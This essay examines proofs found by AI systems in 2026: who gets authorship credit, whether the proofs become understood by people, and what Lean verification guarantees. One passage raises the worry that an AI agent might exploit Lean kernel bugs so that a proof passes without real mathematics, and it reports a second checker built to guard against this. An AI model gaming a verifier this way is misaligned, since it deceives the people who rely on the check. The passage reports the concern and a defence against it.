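Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding statement for three in 1971. For five, mathematicians could not even show that the average is bounded, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A bounded average requires the total over all fields up to size *X* to grow no faster than *X*, but the best previous bound, from 2000, allowed it to grow slightly faster than *X*^(5/4). The new 191-page paper proves that the average is exactly 2, and a 70-page companion shows that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size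 is divisible by three.

DeepMind says that Cogentic, its system of cooperating AI agents, produced both the first discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Pagano teaches at Concordia University in Montreal and is a visiting researcher at DeepMind. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wrote his doctorate under Lenstra. 新智元 calls him the only human collaborator. None of these reports gives the byline or explains it, so the rules have to be tested on DeepMind's account of what each party did.

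The journals' rules and the Leiden Declaration bar Cogentic from being an author, but they allow Pagano to be one if he is willing to answer for all 261 pages and their citations. He has the right expertise, so this is a much better position than OpenAI's in September, when no one on its team specialised in fluids. But readers normally assume that an author found the proof, and DeepMind says Cogentic did. If Pagano signed without explaining this, he would satisfy the rule about responsibility but mislead readers about who found the proof.

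The word "guidance" doesn't make clear what Pagano contributed. The last part of the argument uses homogeneous dynamics, the study of flows on spaces of lattices (regular grids of points), which Faisal notes is rarely used in this area of number theory. If Pagano suggested it, he deserves credit for one of the main ideas, whatever the agents did afterwards. If Cogentic came up with it, Pagano's main contributions may have been choosing the problem and judging the answers. DeepMind could show who introduced the idea by publishing his exchanges with the system.

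A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers from Cogentic. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that no person was involved beyond the initial prompt. Typing in a problem is less than mathematicians expect of an author. Under the Leiden rules, someone must study these papers closely enough to take responsibility for them, and would then be the author of results they had only read.

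### Other ways of giving credit

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and hardly anyone objects to it in principle. If DeepMind says what Pagano did, readers can decide how much credit he deserves. But naming a tool does not reveal whose ideas its output contains. Buckmaster listed the models that he and Alpöge had used, and neither they nor their readers can tell which older papers or private drafts those models had learned from.

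The Navier–Stokes calls suggest a serious objection to Tao's plan to give more prestige to people who digest proofs. OpenAI was in effect offering Buckmaster credit for digestion, since he would have rewritten a proof that its agents had found. While only the company has the proof, it decides who may earn this credit and can attach conditions. The problem mostly disappears once the proof is public and anyone can try to explain it. Companies that want to reward digestion fairly should therefore publish a proof before looking for people to explain it.

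Weinreich would replace authorship with co-ownership. Any mathematician who showed an author's understanding of a paper could claim to be one of its owners, even years after publication. Some papers would have two or three owners and others hundreds, and journals would decide what counts as evidence of understanding. This would suit the six Cogentic papers, which would begin with no owners and gain them as people learned the arguments. Anyone could then see which results nobody understood yet.

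Co-ownership does not record who was first. Someone who mastered Zhang's theorem this year would own it as fully as Zhang does, although Zhang took the risk of working on it when nobody knew whether it could be proved. Young mathematicians would have less reason to take such risks, and a committee would learn little about who can find something new. A journal could fix this by recording the discoverer separately, but it would still need a rule for discoveries by machines. The examinations would also take a lot of time. Weinreich admits that explaining a whole paper in detail often fills a graduate course. If 20 people each claimed ownership of one long paper, experts would have to sit through about 20 courses. Weinreich thinks mathematicians will have the time if they are no longer writing papers.

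Another possibility is a collective author, which mathematicians have accepted before. A group of mostly French mathematicians has published textbooks as Nicolas Bourbaki since the 1930s, and contributors to the Polymath projects have signed papers with a shared pseudonym. Weinreich mentions suggestions that theorems could likewise be credited to Claude or to thousands of human co-authors. He rejects both because neither ensures that anyone understands the result or takes responsibility for it. Bourbaki and Polymath worked because the people behind those names understood the mathematics and could correct it. Claude can produce a correction when someone asks, but it has no reputation to lose and cannot be held to a promise.

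A company is a better candidate for credit than a machine, because it can promise to fix errors, as OpenAI did for its October papers. Bubeck is also right that a model's proof depends on many more employees than the few who prompted it. But the proof also depends on people outside the company, because the model learned its mathematics from their papers. The Leiden group writes that AI may obscure the "collective human labor behind a result" but does not replace it. If OpenAI's engineers deserve a share of the credit for a proof, so do the mathematicians whose methods the model used. Mathematicians have always given that kind of credit by citing earlier work, which AI systems do badly.

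## Whether AI-found proofs become shared human knowledge

A citation shows where an idea came from, but it does little good if nobody can explain the idea. The signatories feared that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground" and keep mathematicians from passing ideas to one another. Testing that fear requires a definition of shared knowledge. A proof has become shared knowledge when experts who did not find it can explain why it works, other people have used its ideas on new problems, and somebody teaches it.

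Teaching belongs to canonical form, the last of Tao's five stages, which can take decades to reach. The first big AI result of 2026 came out in May, so by early December most of these proofs could fairly be judged only on whether anyone could explain them yet. Some older proofs, which mathematicians have had much longer to study, show that ideas can fail to spread whether or not a machine is involved.

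### How Thurston emptied a field

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston describes what happened to the study of foliations, which divide a space into layers like the sheets in a stack of paper. His early theorems in the 1970s included one that determines which spaces have a foliation of a basic kind. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

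Thurston's work had left many interesting questions open, and he thought people could probably have answered them. He blamed his papers, which relied on background few readers shared, so newcomers found it hard to learn how he thought. He also came to see that his colleagues wanted to understand the subject themselves and needed their own theorems to build careers on.

He took a different approach to three-dimensional spaces. He had a sweeping conjecture about their geometry and could prove a large part of it, but he put much of his effort into lectures, widely copied notes and explanations of how he thought. He was slow to publish full proofs, which left theorems for other people to prove. This field flourished, and Grigori Perelman later proved the whole conjecture, including the Poincaré conjecture.

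Speed was probably not the whole cause of the exodus, because Thurston was far ahead of his colleagues both times. This account is his own recollection, and the two subjects differed in other ways, but his diagnosis fits the AI companies uncomfortably well. OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof that specialists could barely read, and left none of the theorem for anyone else to prove. A company could act like the older Thurston, for instance by publishing a key idea and letting other people finish the proof, but that would make a poor benchmark for its AI.

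Tao quotes the standard that Thurston arrived at, which is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

### Two proofs that hardly anyone reads in full

The classification of finite simple groups is better known than its proof. Mathematicians use the list of groups as a tool, but the proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Human authors created this gap over several decades, and it widens whenever an expert on one part of the proof retires without having taught someone else.

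In October 2026, the AI company Axiom released a version of the whole proof in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines. Most of the mistakes they found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they found a problem in a published argument for this theorem and used a different argument.

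Mathematicians had been right to trust the theorem, but the written proof they had passed on was incomplete. AI repaired the record, which helps later readers. It did not make the proof easier to learn, because 43 million lines are also too long for anyone to read.

The proof of the four colour theorem is the usual example of one that people cannot follow in full because a computer did part of it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a smaller map would also need five colours, which contradicts the choice of the smallest map.

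But people devised the strategy for proving the four colour theorem, and a lecturer can explain it in an hour. The computer only checked the cases, which are so alike that reading them would have taught very little. When an AI system finds a whole proof, the new idea may be in a part that nobody has read. The theorem is therefore a less reassuring precedent than Nguyen suggested, although it shows that mathematicians can get used to a proof they cannot check by hand.

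### What a computer check guarantees

Until recently, people wrote formal proofs, which a computer can check, by hand. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent about 20 person-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how, in 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs in days.

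Passing Lean's check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct. Yang-Hui He points out that even the best journals have published papers that are wrong. Mathematicians have come to trust a proof checked against Mathlib, Lean's main library, at least as much as one that has passed the strictest peer review (He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*).

A reader still has to know what the computer checked. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions to ask. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind? Does the code run? Does it prove that statement and not another? Could it have passed only because of a bug in Lean?

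Buzzard shows how easily the statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's "natural numbers" include zero. A version written for natural numbers would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A different slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and then the computer would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

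This problem arose in OpenAI's October release. Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. By his count, about 250 main results had formal statements, fewer than the 300 that Signal Desk reported. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean files beside a paper could easily have assumed they covered its main theorem.

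The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that they are correct, presumably because an error in any group on the list would have made the theorem false.

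Bugs in Lean are a smaller but real worry. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent do this unless asked. He nevertheless wrote a second checker, con-leche, and supplied a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

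Even a perfect check doesn't provide most of what Thurston wanted. The kernel checks every step in the same way, so passing the check doesn't show which steps were hard or where the new idea is. This would not trouble Hales much, because he values mathematics above all for its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a verified theorem is useful for that purpose as soon as it appears.

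Some enthusiasts want to translate all known mathematics into code as fast as possible, and one project asks people to imagine a trillion lines. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in formal proof, is generally optimistic about AI but warns that a hasty effort would probably do "lasting damage". For example, thousands of later proofs could come to depend on definitions that no person has read.

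### Navier–Stokes and the Jacobian conjecture

Few mathematicians doubted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but two weeks after the announcement James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans". He complained that it did not show which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea connected with other work. He thought it could help the field if it were seriously rewritten.

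Specialists knew where the approach came from and could describe the shrinking vortex in OpenAI's example, but they lacked a guide to the 166 pages. Tristan Buckmaster hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide new tools for complicated fluid motion, and eventually better models of turbulence. A list of correct estimates does not provide these until somebody works out which estimates would be useful elsewhere.

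It is unclear how much more of the proof specialists have understood since September. On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's solution, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger one, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI had therefore not exhausted the subject. But the two men were already experts and had been working on such problems with AI for more than a year, so their success is little evidence of whether a doctoral student could still find a good problem there.

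The Jacobian counterexample is much easier to read. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space according to polynomial formulas. One example in two dimensions sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). Subtracting *x*² from the second coordinate undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches small regions, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original.

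A map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture, because no inverse could send that place back to both points. Anyone with the formulas can check this by calculating the determinant and trying the two points. The AI model Fable found such a map in three dimensions, which settles the conjecture for three or more dimensions but not for two. Weinreich agrees that people can easily verify the example by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from.

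Weinreich complained that Tao's explanation of the map's origin reported an AI model's thoughts. For passing on knowledge, though, who wrote the explanation matters less than whether a reader could then construct a similar map herself. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers can.

The tens of follow-up papers that appeared within a week suggest that the idea was fruitful, but they are weaker evidence of understanding than they would have been two years earlier. When people wrote their own papers, an author who extended a method had almost certainly learned it, whereas an author can now ask a model to extend it. Citations will therefore become increasingly weak evidence that an idea has spread among people, and talks and conversations may be better evidence.

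### How people checked the Riemann proof

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count is always close to that estimate. By 2026 mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years.

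Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt (Torres, *No. 035*, 2026, summarising Quanta Magazine's report). Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). So at least one person knew the general plan before anyone else saw the proof.

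On 20 November Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, explaining that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge wrote that he had let the proof grow because he couldn't "produce anything readable anyway", and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

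Within a day, volunteers had established that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before Alpöge began his release. Dozens of people ran the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof.

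The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check at the University of Waterloo. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, so a check has to look for these hidden gaps. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules such gaps out. A separately written checking program went through the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

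Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a human proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft was in ordinary mathematical language, but that did not make it reliable. Mathematicians had good reason to accept the 17-million-line proof first, even though it was unreadable.

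### How far people can explain it

Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted on the first day that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, and they did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting its ideas would take years, and the first attempts began almost at once.

On 21 November, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide he had written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By the next day he had expanded it to 265 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. They also made a longer edition for people to read. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, drew on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work to give a much shorter derivation.

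These accounts outline the argument. Suppose one of the zeros lies off the line where Riemann thought they all were. Then a function built from a weighted sum over primes would have a pole, a point near which its values go to infinity. A strong enough upper bound on the sum rules out the pole, so the zero cannot exist.

The hard part is proving the bound. Rubinstein reduces it to 13 statements in fairly classical language, but his guide does not fully prove any of them, and for some inputs he refers readers to the Lean code. Holtz also leaves an essential arithmetic estimate underived, and says so. So after 12 days, people could explain why the bound would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but neither account explained why the bound is true. That is still fast progress on an argument that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

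The rewriting also shows that the first version of a machine's proof can be a poor guide to how long the argument has to be. The table uses figures from Hales, Axiom and Rubinstein.

| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Lines at first | Lines after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People, in about 20 years of combined work | 500,000 | – |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | AI system from the company Math Inc. | 500,000 | 200,000 |
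| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's AI, in 11 days | 13 million | – |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom's AI agents, in 24 days | 43.1 million | – |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | 17 million | 76,000, or 300,000 in the readable edition |

Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as his compact one, so a shorter proof is not always easier to learn from.

The signatories had worried that too few mathematicians would come forward, but in this case many did within hours, some with university computing clusters. This is encouraging, though the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and people would have read a proof of it in almost any form. A better test would be an obscure result from the October release that nobody has a personal reason to study.

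Frank Calegari, who had been scathing about OpenAI's writing, was far more cheerful about this proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, on his blog Persiflage (2026), he looked forward to learning more about it "as we collectively come to understand it". He expected many results of similar significance if AI kept improving at the same rate. He agreed with Tsimerman that people who want personal glory are in the wrong place, but thought that those who want understanding have much to look forward to. On this view, solving a famous problem creates new work in a field instead of ending it. Thurston thought much the same about foliations, but people still left the field.

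### How referees graded AI proofs

First Proof, the controlled test with ten research problems, suggests that AI systems can write for mathematicians, though the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs might give the opposite impression. Referees graded the solutions in its second batch for exposition as well as correctness, so a correct argument that a specialist could hardly follow would have been unlikely to pass. Jiang and colleagues add that the project assesses attribution separately.

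As reported earlier, seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but this counts only the best attempt at each problem, so it doesn't show how often a typical attempt passed. If each of the four systems tried each problem once, they produced 40 solutions, of which between 7 and 28 passed. The chance of getting a passing proof from one attempt by one system could therefore have been anywhere from about 18% to 70%.

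The problems also differed from Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in that their contributors had already solved them, so each was known to have a proof that a person could find and follow. AI systems can evidently write up arguments of that size fairly well, but nobody knows if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof of that size.

Tao wrote in August that more batches would follow. It is unclear whether referees have graded one since. A batch with proofs too long for one person to find would help most in judging the signatories' fears, but would also be the hardest to referee.

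### Whether AI will explain proofs better than people do

If AI systems become better teachers than mathematicians, as Litt's imagined machine would be, a shortage of volunteers will matter much less. A model has practical advantages over a human author because it can answer a reader's questions, start from what she already knows and explain the same lemma repeatedly.

Some early evidence supports this. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes a commentator whose colleague found one of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, asked Claude for a better version and got one. The commentator asked why OpenAI had not done this itself. The colleague's result suggests that some of the unreadable writing came from haste rather than from a limit of the technology. The commentator still predicted that people would write the enlightening accounts, and that this would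 take time.

The Riemann proof gives evidence both ways. Three AI models helped Rubinstein produce hundreds of pages in two days, which no person could have done alone, but those pages left the central bound unproved. Perhaps the models will fill the gaps within weeks. But long notes can include every step of an argument without showing why anyone would have thought of it, which is what Thurston found he had failed to pass on.

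Private explanations might also spread less well than public ones. If 50 people each ask a model to explain a proof, they may learn different names and pictures for the same ideas. Mathematicians who have read the same notes or sat through the same lectures can talk to one another more easily. This is a guess, and a good machine-written text that everybody read would avoid the problem.

No published study appears to have compared human and AI explanations of the same research proof, though such a study would not cost much. Researchers would choose several proofs that AI systems found and a specialist has since written up, and have a model write its own account of each. They would randomly assign doctoral students in the field to one version or the other, with the author's name removed, and give them all the same amount of time to study it. Another group could question a model as they read,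 since a written text alone would not show what AI tutors do best.

A month later, without AI, the students would explain the main idea to an expert, look for an error the researchers planted in the argument, and try to prove a variation of the theorem. Asking them how much they had learned would not be enough, because students in the Turkish school trial misjudged this.

If students who learned from AI did as well on the variation as the others, mathematical knowledge could be passed on with far fewer human explainers than the signatories think necessary. If they could repeat the explanation but not use it, Thurston's complaint about his own early papers would apply to AI too.

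Effects on whole fields will take longer to see. Mathematicians left the study of foliations within a couple of years, so by about 2028 departments should notice if students are avoiding fluid singularities or the theory of prime numbers. It will be hard to tell why, because students who fear there will be no jobs have reason to leave every field of mathematics.
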